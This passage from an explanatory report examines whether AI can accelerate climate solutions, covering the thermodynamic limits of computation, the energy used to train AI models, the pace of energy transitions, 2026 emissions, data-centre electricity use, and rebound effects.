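Evidence from physical science is weaker. DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample the next year and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Geothermal energy provides a better example. In 2025 the company Zanskar, which uses AI to search for underground heat, drilled in Nevada and confirmed a hot reservoir that showed no sign at the surface. *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth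 the Risks* (2026), an investor's article in Heatmap News, argues from prospects like these that climate-technology companies should welcome AI.

Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) objects that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do rather than what it can do now. Hassabis partly agrees. He told the Stanford audience that there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the industry has to cure cancer instead of just talking about it.

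Robots are further behind. In 2025, humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. This was useful work, but the robots repeated one movement in a building designed for it, while Altman's argument depends on machines that can run a copper mine.

Amodei's essay is unusual among the optimistic ones because it lists what would slow even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter":

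- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and materials age at rates that thinking does not change, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do. Nuclear power is one of his examples of a technology that works but that regulation and misplaced fear have held back.
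- Physical laws are absolute. "Pudding does not unstir", he writes.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing experiments that need less waiting, but never around the physical laws. This is a reasonable answer for medicine, where a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone who is ill by then. But an ice sheet may be lost before better experiments are invented. Nate Hagens, who presents the podcast The Great Simplification, replies to Amodei that the real limits are energy, materials, infrastructure, governance and incentives. Amodei's list includes several of these, so the two disagree mainly about how quickly intelligence can ease them.

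### Knowledge or deployment?

Friedman objected that people already know how to decarbonise but lack the will. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical paper written for the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, develops this objection. Problems such as climate change persist partly because huge numbers of people and companies act in their own short-term interest, and someone has to persuade them to act differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and perhaps no such solution exists. The paper concludes that making climate change worse now in order to build a superintelligence would be an unacceptable gamble.

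That conclusion rests partly on doubts about whether AI will become capable enough, and those doubts look weaker after AI's results in mathematics in 2026. But the point about coordination doesn't depend on those doubts, and Hassabis's own test supports it. A dispute over where to put a power line has no simulator for AI to learn from and no measure of success that both sides accept.

The optimists' best reply is that people need less persuasion to cut emissions when doing so is cheaper. Amodei expects AI-assisted research to lower the cost so much that it renders "many of the objections moot". Pakistan shows how price can replace persuasion. It imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because households and businesses, without having to be persuaded to care about the climate, wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power.

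How cheap clean power must become depends on whether it has to replace a planned coal plant or an existing one. Suppose that electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, of which $35 pays for fuel and daily running. Solar power with batteries at $60 gives investors a reason not to build the plant. But once the plant is built, the construction money is spent, and its owner will do better to keep running it until clean power costs less than $35. An AI that cut the price of clean power from $60 to $30 would therefore give owners a financial reason to close existing plants even without a new law, which today's technology cannot do.

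Lower prices do not remove every obstacle to building clean energy. In August 2025 the US government ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and building resumed only after a court intervened. Most of the money had been spent before the order, so cheaper turbines would not have prevented the delay.

Carbon dioxide removal is an even harder case for the optimists, because it produces nothing that households want to buy. Solar panels can win customers by being cheaper than other sources of electricity, but removal machines have to compete with doing nothing, which is free. Removing 40 billion tonnes, roughly a year's emissions, would cost $800 billion even at $20 a tonne, far below today's prices for machines that capture the gas from air, and governments would still have to agree on who pays.

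## How little energy can computation use?

Schmidt called electricity AI's natural limit, and Altman called energy the binding constraint on building chips. Both were talking about chips like today's, which use far more energy than the laws of physics require. The physical minimum for ordinary computing is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could be enough to erase about 350 billion billion bits.

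### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is a choice between two states, which people label 0 and 1. Any object with two stable positions can store one. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit for a particle that can sit in either of two neighbouring wells:

1. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be in either well. Physicists measure this uncertainty as entropy, which for W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The memory's entropy is therefore k ln 2.
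2. Erasing the bit means forcing the particle into the 0 well, wherever it started. Only one state is now possible, and since ln 1 = 0, the memory's entropy has fallen to zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

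At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit of memory releases at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹, joules of heat. This minimum does not depend on what the memory is made of. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the principle in 1961.

The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for losing information, which ordinary computers do constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a paper on programs that erase less, notes that processors can discard as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, has no Landauer minimum because its input can be worked out from its output, so no information is lost.

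Some philosophers of physics object that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, largely agrees that it restates the law, but still finds it useful for explaining why certain imagined machines fail. One such machine records which half of a box a single molecule is in, then lets the molecule push a piston, gaining kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the room. If it could erase the record without using energy, it could repeat the cycle forever, powered only by room heat. The objection makes it less likely that a superintelligence could find a loophole, since any way to beat the Landauer limit would also have to beat the second law.

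### The experiments

Nobody tested the principle for about 50 years, because the heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure directly. Researchers eventually learned to calculate it from the movements of a tiny particle and the forces on it.

Bérut and Ciliberto's group reported the first test in 2012. They held a silica bead two micrometres across in water, using a laser that switched rapidly between two points to create the two wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, used moving water to drag the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. The more slowly they did this, the less heat the bead released, and the average heat levelled off at the Landauer limit. Erasure failed in at least 5% of runs, leaving the bead in the wrong well.

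Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure with a smaller particle, which they tracked by camera and pushed with electrodes. Extrapolating to very slow erasure, they found that it required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of energy, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. They then repeated almost the same manipulation but left the particle free to finish in either well, which erased nothing, and the energy required fell to 0.05 kT. This control is the most persuasive part of the experiment because it links the energy use to erasure rather than to pushing the particle. Random kicks from the water sometimes brought the energy for a single run below the limit, but the average did not fall below it.

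*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extends the work to tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) tests a more general form of the principle in clouds of thousands of ultracold rubidium atoms, and its measurements agree with quantum theory.

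Erasing a bit faster takes more energy in any given device. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic vibrating lever as the memory. The group had already come within 1% of the limit with such a lever, but each erasure took about a fifth of a second. By their fitted formula, erasing the bit in nine thousandths of a second takes about 1.6 times the limit. A transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second. Smaller devices settle faster than a lever does, so this result does not rule out memories that are both fast and efficient.

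### Computing without erasing

Landauer wondered whether a computer could avoid the energy loss by never deleting anything. He gave up the idea because the records would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how Bennett solved the problem in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, keeping its intermediate results, and copies the answer into blank memory. Then it runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its starting state without erasing anything. This "reversible computing" takes twice as long in its simplest form, though Bennett later showed that a little extra memory avoids much of the extra time.

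Experiments support the idea. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without destroying information and lost much less than kT ln 2 of energy.

Reversible chips still release some heat, and the faster they run, the more they release. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the relationship precisely in 2022. A chip that runs at a tenth of the speed uses roughly a tenth of the energy for each operation, so ten slow chips could do the work of one fast chip using about a tenth of the electricity. This suits AI, which already splits its calculations among many processors.

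But somebody has to make and buy the other nine chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, nobody would spend $270,000 on nine more chips to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing becomes attractive if chips get much cheaper or if more power is unavailable. A factory run by robots might make the chips cheap, but the limits on construction speed also apply to building that factory.

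Reversible circuits are also harder to design. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists the extra wires, unwanted outputs and backward steps that the conversion adds. The start-up Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded, tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Theory permits much larger reductions.

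### Cold computers, errors and blank memory

Since the limit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 3 K could in principle erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 K. On Earth, however, a refrigerator has to keep it cold. Even an ideal refrigerator needs enough work to pump the heat up to room temperature that the total returns to kT ln 2 per bit at room temperature, and real refrigerators need more work. A computer in deep space could shed its heat to cold surroundings without a refrigerator, but it would need very large radiators because cold surfaces radiate weakly.

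*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports that a superconducting memory can flip a bit using an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C, or about 4 K. At that temperature, an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat, and real ones use several times as much. Refrigeration therefore cancels much of the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

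Reversible computers can't avoid erasure altogether. Sandberg notes in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that heat and radiation flip bits at random, and a machine that corrects these errors has to erase the record of what went wrong. New memory also has to be blanked before use because its bits start in unknown states, and setting them all to 0 is the operation Landauer analysed. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, likewise count resetting memory among the unavoidable losses of reversible machines. But at the Landauer limit these losses are tiny. Blanking a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would release about 23 billionths of a joule.

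Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, a system with average energy E above its minimum can change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. This is about 6 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (Garner and Vedral, 2016) states the bound as an energy of about h/(4t) to flip a bit in time t, though the computer need not turn that energy into heat. Bremermann's bound treats a computer's whole mass as energy and gives a maximum of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Both limits are so far beyond any real machine that they will not affect energy use in the next few centuries.

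### What a training run would need

Training a leading AI model takes roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A current AI server performs about 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the training needs 4 × 10¹³ joules, or 11 gigawatt-hours. That is about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes together use in a year.

Suppose each operation erases 1,000 bits and each erasure releases exactly the Landauer limit at room temperature. The whole run then erases 10²⁹ bits and releases 2.9 × 10⁸ joules, or 80 kilowatt-hours, about enough to charge one large electric car. The earlier figure is about 140,000 times as large.

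The 11 gigawatt-hour estimate leaves out cooling and assumes that the chips are always busy, but in practice they spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real run could easily use twice as much. The 80 kilowatt-hour minimum assumes very slow erasure, error-free memory and 1,000 erasures per operation, a round number for an ordinary kind of circuit. A design that erased only 10 bits per operation would lower the minimum to 0.8 kilowatt-hours, and a reversible one could go lower still.

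The gap means the second law isn't why AI uses so much power today, but it doesn't mean engineers know how to close it. Current chipmaking methods will probably stop improving long before the gap is closed.

### The limits of present chips

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100 before progress stops, though the true figure could be about five times higher or lower. At their central estimate, the same training run would use about 100 megawatt-hours, over a hundred times less than now but still 1,200 times the Landauer figure.

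Conventional chips use more energy than the Landauer limit partly because their bits have to be reliable. Heat jostles the electrons in a transistor, so the energy barrier between 0 and 1 has to be 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit to keep the bit from flipping by itself. A reversible chip could recover most of that energy, but a conventional one turns it into heat every time it switches.

Wires are a bigger problem. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Transistors have become much smaller, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did in 2007. By Ho and colleagues' figures, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much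 energy as multiplying it by another, so designers try to keep data close to the processor and use each number many times once it arrives.

Efficiency has also been improving more slowly since 2000. Computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but have doubled only about every 2.7 years since then. Graphics chips, which are used for AI, improved at that slower rate in the 15 years to 2023. Sandberg extrapolated from the older rate to estimate that computers would reach the Landauer limit around 2048. At the slower rate, a 140,000-fold improvement would take about 46 years, and conventional chips would reach the end of their remaining 200-fold improvement in the mid-2040s.

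AI developers also save energy by using less precise numbers. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so 4-bit arithmetic can take about a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate the rounding surprisingly well, but a number can't have fewer than one bit, so most of this saving can be made only once.

Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes reversible chips, optical chips and designs that compute inside the memory. An AI that was good at engineering might develop these sooner than people would. But Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that hardware based on new physical effects would still have to wait for experiments, because simulating matter in enough detail to replace an experiment is usually even slower than running it.

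### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. At today's efficiency, the energy for one training run could power the brains of more than 3,000 people from birth to adulthood. This comparison somewhat understates AI's efficiency, since a company can copy a trained model and use it for millions of people at once, while every child has to learn from scratch. It also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a baby's brain.

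Comparing operations is harder because nobody knows how to count them in a brain. Takahashi uses 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and other estimates differ from his by a factor of a hundred or more. At 20 watts, his figure gives 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per joule, about 200 times as many as the AI server and close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the best conventional chip.

The brain's power use alone proves that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts. An equally efficient one-gigawatt data centre could run the equivalent of 50 million human brains. This doesn't prove that engineers can match the brain, or that a mind far above the human level would use energy as efficiently. Takahashi expects performance far beyond the human level to take a great deal of energy on conventional computers. Even so, anyone who argues that a lack of energy makes superintelligence impossible has to explain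 why machines must remain so much less efficient than brains.

### How much energy would a singularity need?

Sandberg's answer depends on what "singularity" means. If it means accelerating change, energy use could rise or fall. When he wrote, computers were becoming more efficient about as fast as the world was adding computing capacity, so the two trends roughly cancelled. If it means a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, it doesn't require any particular amount of energy.

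A sudden reorganisation of society might resemble the melting of ice, which absorbs a fixed amount of heat before the water gets any warmer. The change could then take a large, one-off amount of energy. But some physical transitions don't need this extra energy, and Sandberg sees no reason why a social transition of that type would. In other models, growth speeds up until it causes a crisis, and resource use usually rises steeply.

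Sandberg also considers the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's idea that more complex systems use more power per kilogram. A system that uses a lot of power per kilogram has to be small, because heat from its interior must escape through its surface. On this view, a singularity might be a dense local burst that uses up whatever is nearby and perhaps spreads. Sandberg contrasts this with a "quiet singularity", in which advanced thinking needs very little energy. Today's evidence fits neither picture well, since AI companies are building very large data centres while the brain shows that much smaller machines are possible.

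*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) examines the version in which ability becomes infinite at a definite date. It assumes that ability I grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ, where a is a constant and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If p is 1 and ability grows at exactly this rate, it grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If p is 2, a is 0.1 per year and I starts at 1, ability becomes infinite within ten years. A fixed power supply can rule this out if every improvement requires some minimum number of bit erasures, because the Landauer limit then caps the rate of improvement.

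The result is sound, but it still allows an enormous increase in computation. At the Landauer limit, with 1,000 erasures per operation, a one-gigawatt data centre could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations every second. With today's servers, the same data centre would need 11 hours to complete one. Kurzweil's singularity, in which growth rates stay finite, is well below that limit.

The Landauer limit prevents ordinary computing from growing forever on a fixed supply of power, but it does not rule out a superintelligence, or even mean that one would need much electricity. Present chips and slow grid connections cause the shortage of power for data centres. This shortage limits how fast computing can grow, and better hardware could ease it.

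However, even if computation needed very little energy, physical industry would still need a lot. The 80 kilowatt-hours that could in principle train a leading AI model would separate only about 40 kilograms of iron from its ore, even in a perfect process. A superintelligence that ran on 20 watts would still need a great deal of energy to build a wind farm, and all the energy its industries used would end up as heat on the planet.

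## How fast is energy supply changing now, and what is AI doing to emissions?

New sources of energy have usually taken decades to replace old ones. Solar power and electric cars are spreading faster than that history suggests, but not yet fast enough to bring world emissions down for good. AI's emissions are still a small part of the total. Some economists estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by much more than it adds.

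### How long energy transitions take

The scientist Vaclav Smil makes the best-known case that energy transitions are slow in *Energy Transitions* (2010). He measures each transition from the year a source first supplies 5% of the world's energy. Coal passed that mark around 1840 and took about 60 years to reach 50%. Oil passed it around 1915 and has never reached 50%. Natural gas passed it around 1930 and still supplies only about a quarter. Transitions are slow because a new fuel needs mines or wells, a way to transport it and machines that run on it, and people keep their old machines until they wear out.

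Wind and solar generated about 5,500 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is 3% of the world's energy use, or around 7% counting the fuel that power stations would have burned to generate the same electricity. If their share grew as coal's did, they would supply half of the world's energy in the 2080s.

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool answered in *How long will it take?* (2016) with a list of faster cases. France raised nuclear power from about 8% of its electricity in 1974 to about 65% in 1985. Ontario got a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none after 2014. Indonesia's government wanted households to stop cooking with kerosene, and the number of gas stoves there rose from about 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009.

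Smil replied that single countries are a poor guide to the world. France changed its power stations, but French drivers kept buying petrol. Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet (2016) added that the fast cases leave out the years engineers had already spent developing the technology. France, for instance, built its reactors under an American licence. This objection applies strongly to a fusion reactor that an AI might design in 2030, but only weakly to solar panels and batteries, which engineers have already spent years developing.

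### Current growth

Renewables other than hydropower supplied 2.0% of the world's electricity in 2005, 6.8% in 2015 and 19.8% in 2025, according to Hausfather's *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil fuel power into reverse for first time ever* reports that solar output grew by 636 terawatt-hours and wind output by 205 terawatt-hours in 2025.

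The use of batteries and electric cars is growing quickly too. BloombergNEF's 2025 price survey found that battery packs for storing grid power cost $70 per kilowatt-hour, 45% less than a year earlier. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) forecasts that electric cars will make up more than a quarter of new car sales this year.

According to the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, renewables supplied 99% of the growth in electricity generation in 2025, but clean electricity covered only 40% of the growth in energy demand (*Clean electricity supplied 40% of new energy demand in 2025*, 2026). Fossil fuels supplied the rest, because most cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel directly. To cover all the growth, the world would have to add about 2.5 times as much clean electricity each year as it did in 2025.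 Yearly additions would reach that level in five years if they grew by 20% a year. The requirement is somewhat lower in practice, because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than the machines they replace.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that solar panels will generate more electricity than coal by 2035, and renewables will generate half of all electricity, if governments carry out their announced policies (Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026)). Electricity's share of the energy that people and businesses consume would rise only from 23% to 29% over the same decade, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). The slow pace of change that Smil describes may therefore no longer apply to power stations, though it still applies to the equipment that uses the energy.

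### What is holding construction back

About 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection in the United States, well over the capacity of all its existing power stations. The problem is smaller than the size of the queue suggests, since developers often apply for several sites and build on one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 14% of the capacity that joined US queues between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. In Europe, 375 gigawatts of renewables and 455 gigawatts of battery storage are waiting for connections or permits.

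China connects projects faster, but its grid cannot always use what they produce. China wasted nearly 10% of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2026, and Carbon Brief blames such waste for a 2% rise in the country's carbon dioxide emissions early in the year. New power lines would help. A renewable project generally takes one to five years to build, but transmission can take three to five times longer, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*.

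Equipment is also in short supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer, and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines. It aimed to be making 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026, so a new customer faced a wait of about four years.

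Permitting is the easiest of these limits to relax, because a legislature can change the rules. In 2022 Germany declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest, and by 2024 the capacity of newly approved onshore wind farms had more than tripled. National differences also suggest that politics matters more than technology. In 2025 China was adding 397 gigawatts of renewables a year, compared with 43 in the United States. The Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson calculates that at those rates China could run entirely on renewable energy by 2051 and the United States by 2148 (pv magazine's *US would reach 100% renewable energy by 2148 at current pace* (2026)). His dates assume that each country keeps its 2025 pace, so they show how fast each is moving now but are poor forecasts.

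The lifetime of existing equipment is harder to change. A coal plant typically runs for about 40 years, and many of Asia's are less than 15 years old. Dan Tong and colleagues (2019) calculated that the power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers that existed in 2018 would emit another 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their usual lifetimes.

Cars show how slowly existing machines are replaced. There are about 1.4 billion cars in the world, and people buy roughly 85 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 16 years. Even if every car sold from tomorrow were electric, half the cars on the road would still burn fuel eight years from now.

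AI could shorten some of these delays. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has been working with Google since 2025 on AI tools for the engineering studies that each new connection needs. But faster studies would not speed up transformer deliveries or lead anyone to close a five-year-old coal plant.

### Emissions in 2026

Fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an annual accounting by more than 90 research institutions. This would be the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020. The estimate is preliminary and ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise (Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026)).

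The war in Iran explains much of the decline. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, and prices soared. Oil emissions should fall by 1.9%, or roughly 0.24 billion tonnes, which is more than the net decline of about 0.15 billion. Gas emissions are falling by 0.3%, while coal emissions are rising by 0.6%. China's emissions also fell, by 1% in the second quarter, as oil use dropped by 9%, even though coal-fired generation was rising (Myllyvirta, in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026*).

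Some drivers bought an electric car because of the oil price and will keep it, but others only drove less. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects emissions to rebound "when the oil tensions go away", as they did after the pandemic and the financial crisis (Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026)).

Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. The increase comes from fires in peat and damaged forests in south-east Asia, where a strong El Niño has dried the land. Carbon Brief calculates that without it, the total would have fallen slightly to 42.6 billion. Emissions at the 2026 rate would use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C in less than four years.

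The longer trend is more encouraging. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. A companion study in *Nature Climate Change*, led by Le Quéré, estimates how much of the slowdown clean technology explains by comparing actual emissions with what they would have been if fossil fuels had done the same work. Solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes in 2025 and should avoid 4.6 billion in 2026, while the amount avoided by electric vehicles should rise from 0.19 to 0.24 billion. This increase offsets about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising demand would otherwise cause.

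Estimates of avoided emissions depend on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits clean electricity with avoiding 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025. That is too much for wind and solar alone, so it must include older sources such as dams and nuclear plants.

According to a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of the companion study, 央广网's *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (2026), economic growth and changing energy use could add 2.59 billion tonnes a year to emissions by 2028. Solar, wind and electric vehicles would offset 1.64 billion tonnes of that on current trends, or about 2 billion with faster deployment. Emissions would rise in both cases, so this year's fall probably isn't the start of a lasting decline.

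### Electricity use and emissions of data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.5% of the world's electricity, and it includes power for video streaming, banking and other services as well as AI. Their electricity use rose by 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3% (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

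Le Quéré's study estimates that this growth added about 0.03 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since a 17% rise to 485 terawatt-hours is an increase of about 70, and generating a kilowatt-hour releases around 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide on average worldwide. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that all data centres emitted 0.286 billion tonnes in total in 2025, which The Straits Times' *Data centres emitting more CO2 than thought, study shows* describes as 57% above the IEA's figure. That puts the IEA's own estimate at about 0.18 billion tonnes, or half a percent of fossil emissions.

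The *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than the 950 that the IEA projected earlier this year. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the growth in their electricity use (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026)). Data centre emissions would rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026)), while electricity use would more than double, so the IEA must expect the power to become cleaner.

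This is modest growth by world standards. Solar generation grew more in 2025 alone than data centres' electricity use is likely to grow in the next five years. But new solar panels in China can't power a data centre in Virginia, and an operator that can't get a grid connection may buy gas turbines that will run for decades. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply. They also compete with wind and solar farms for transformers. The IEA says it has already lowered its forecast because of shortages of power equipment, memory chips and advanced chip packaging.

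Estimates based on data centres' electricity use miss part of AI's effect on emissions. In *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, Vanderbauwhede (2026) adds the emissions from making servers and constructing the buildings, and finds them considerable. He also argues that power companies are keeping fossil plants open for AI demand that may never come. If the demand doesn't come, the companies will want to sell the electricity to other customers, and the emissions will not appear in any estimate for data centres.

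### How much could AI save?

The most prominent estimate comes from *Green and intelligent*, a 2025 paper in *npj Climate Action* by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. They calculate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. They put the extra emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so the lowest saving is twice the highest addition.

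Their method begins with a path on which low-carbon technologies spread at the expected rate. They then estimate how much AI could improve those technologies or speed up their adoption, and count the difference in emissions as AI's contribution. They do this for three sectors:

| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Manage grids better and get up to 20% more output from wind and solar capacity | 1.8 |
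| Meat and dairy | Help develop substitutes that are cheaper and taste better | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | Improve batteries and encourage car-sharing | 0.5–0.6 |

More than half of the upper estimate depends on people eating different food. AI may well help chemists find a better plant protein, but shoppers have to choose it, and American sales of plant-based meat have been falling since 2021. The electricity estimate is easier to believe because grid operators already want accurate forecasts of wind and sunshine, although better forecasts do little for a wind farm still waiting for a grid connection.

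The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) considered only existing AI applications in the energy system and gave a lower figure of about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if they were widely adopted. It found no sign that wide adoption was happening by itself. A year later, the agency still reported weak policy support. Policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand, and open-data policies cover only 10% of electricity consumption (Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*).

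Both estimates describe a potential saving, calculated as the difference between two hypothetical futures. Measuring an actual saving requires comparing what happened with AI to what happened without it. Google did this in 2016, when it let a DeepMind system recommend settings for a data centre's cooling equipment. Engineers switched the recommendations on and off, and the cooling used 40% less energy with them on. No comparable test exists for the world economy. A saving would not show up in the emissions totals either, because the uncertainty in this year's fossil estimate alone spans about 0.8 billion tonnes.

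Stern's comparison also leaves out harm from the ways AI is used. Software that finds underground heat for geothermal companies can also find oil, and nobody has made a reliable global estimate of the resulting emissions.

### Rebound effects

When a machine becomes more efficient, running it costs less, so people use it more. This rebound effect cancels part of the expected energy saving, and sometimes all of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worth using in more places.

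Rebound can happen in several ways. A driver with a more efficient car may take longer trips or spend the money saved on a flight. If many drivers need less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence and concluded that these effects across the economy may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency. The size of the rebound varies widely. A family whose house is already warm has little reason to heat it further, but demand for computing has so far kept growing. Google's data centres used more than twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2020, despite the better cooling.

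A small experiment suggests how strong the effect could be for self-driving cars. Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week to imitate owning a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because participants sent the cars on errands without a passenger. If AI cut the energy needed per kilometre by 20% and everyone behaved like this, total energy use for driving would rise by 46%. Such a small, short trial is weak evidence for the exact size of the increase, but it is a good reason not to assume that every efficient journey saves energy.

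Policy can limit the rebound. A carbon tax keeps fossil energy from becoming as cheap as efficiency alone would make it. The European Union caps total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry and requires them to hold a permit for every tonne, so a rebound there cannot push emissions above the cap. But an AI that saved energy in a capped factory would not reduce total emissions, because the factory could sell its spare permits to another company. The saving would make the cap cheaper to meet, and emissions would fall further only if governments lowered the cap.

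## How fast could a fully automated economy build new energy supply?

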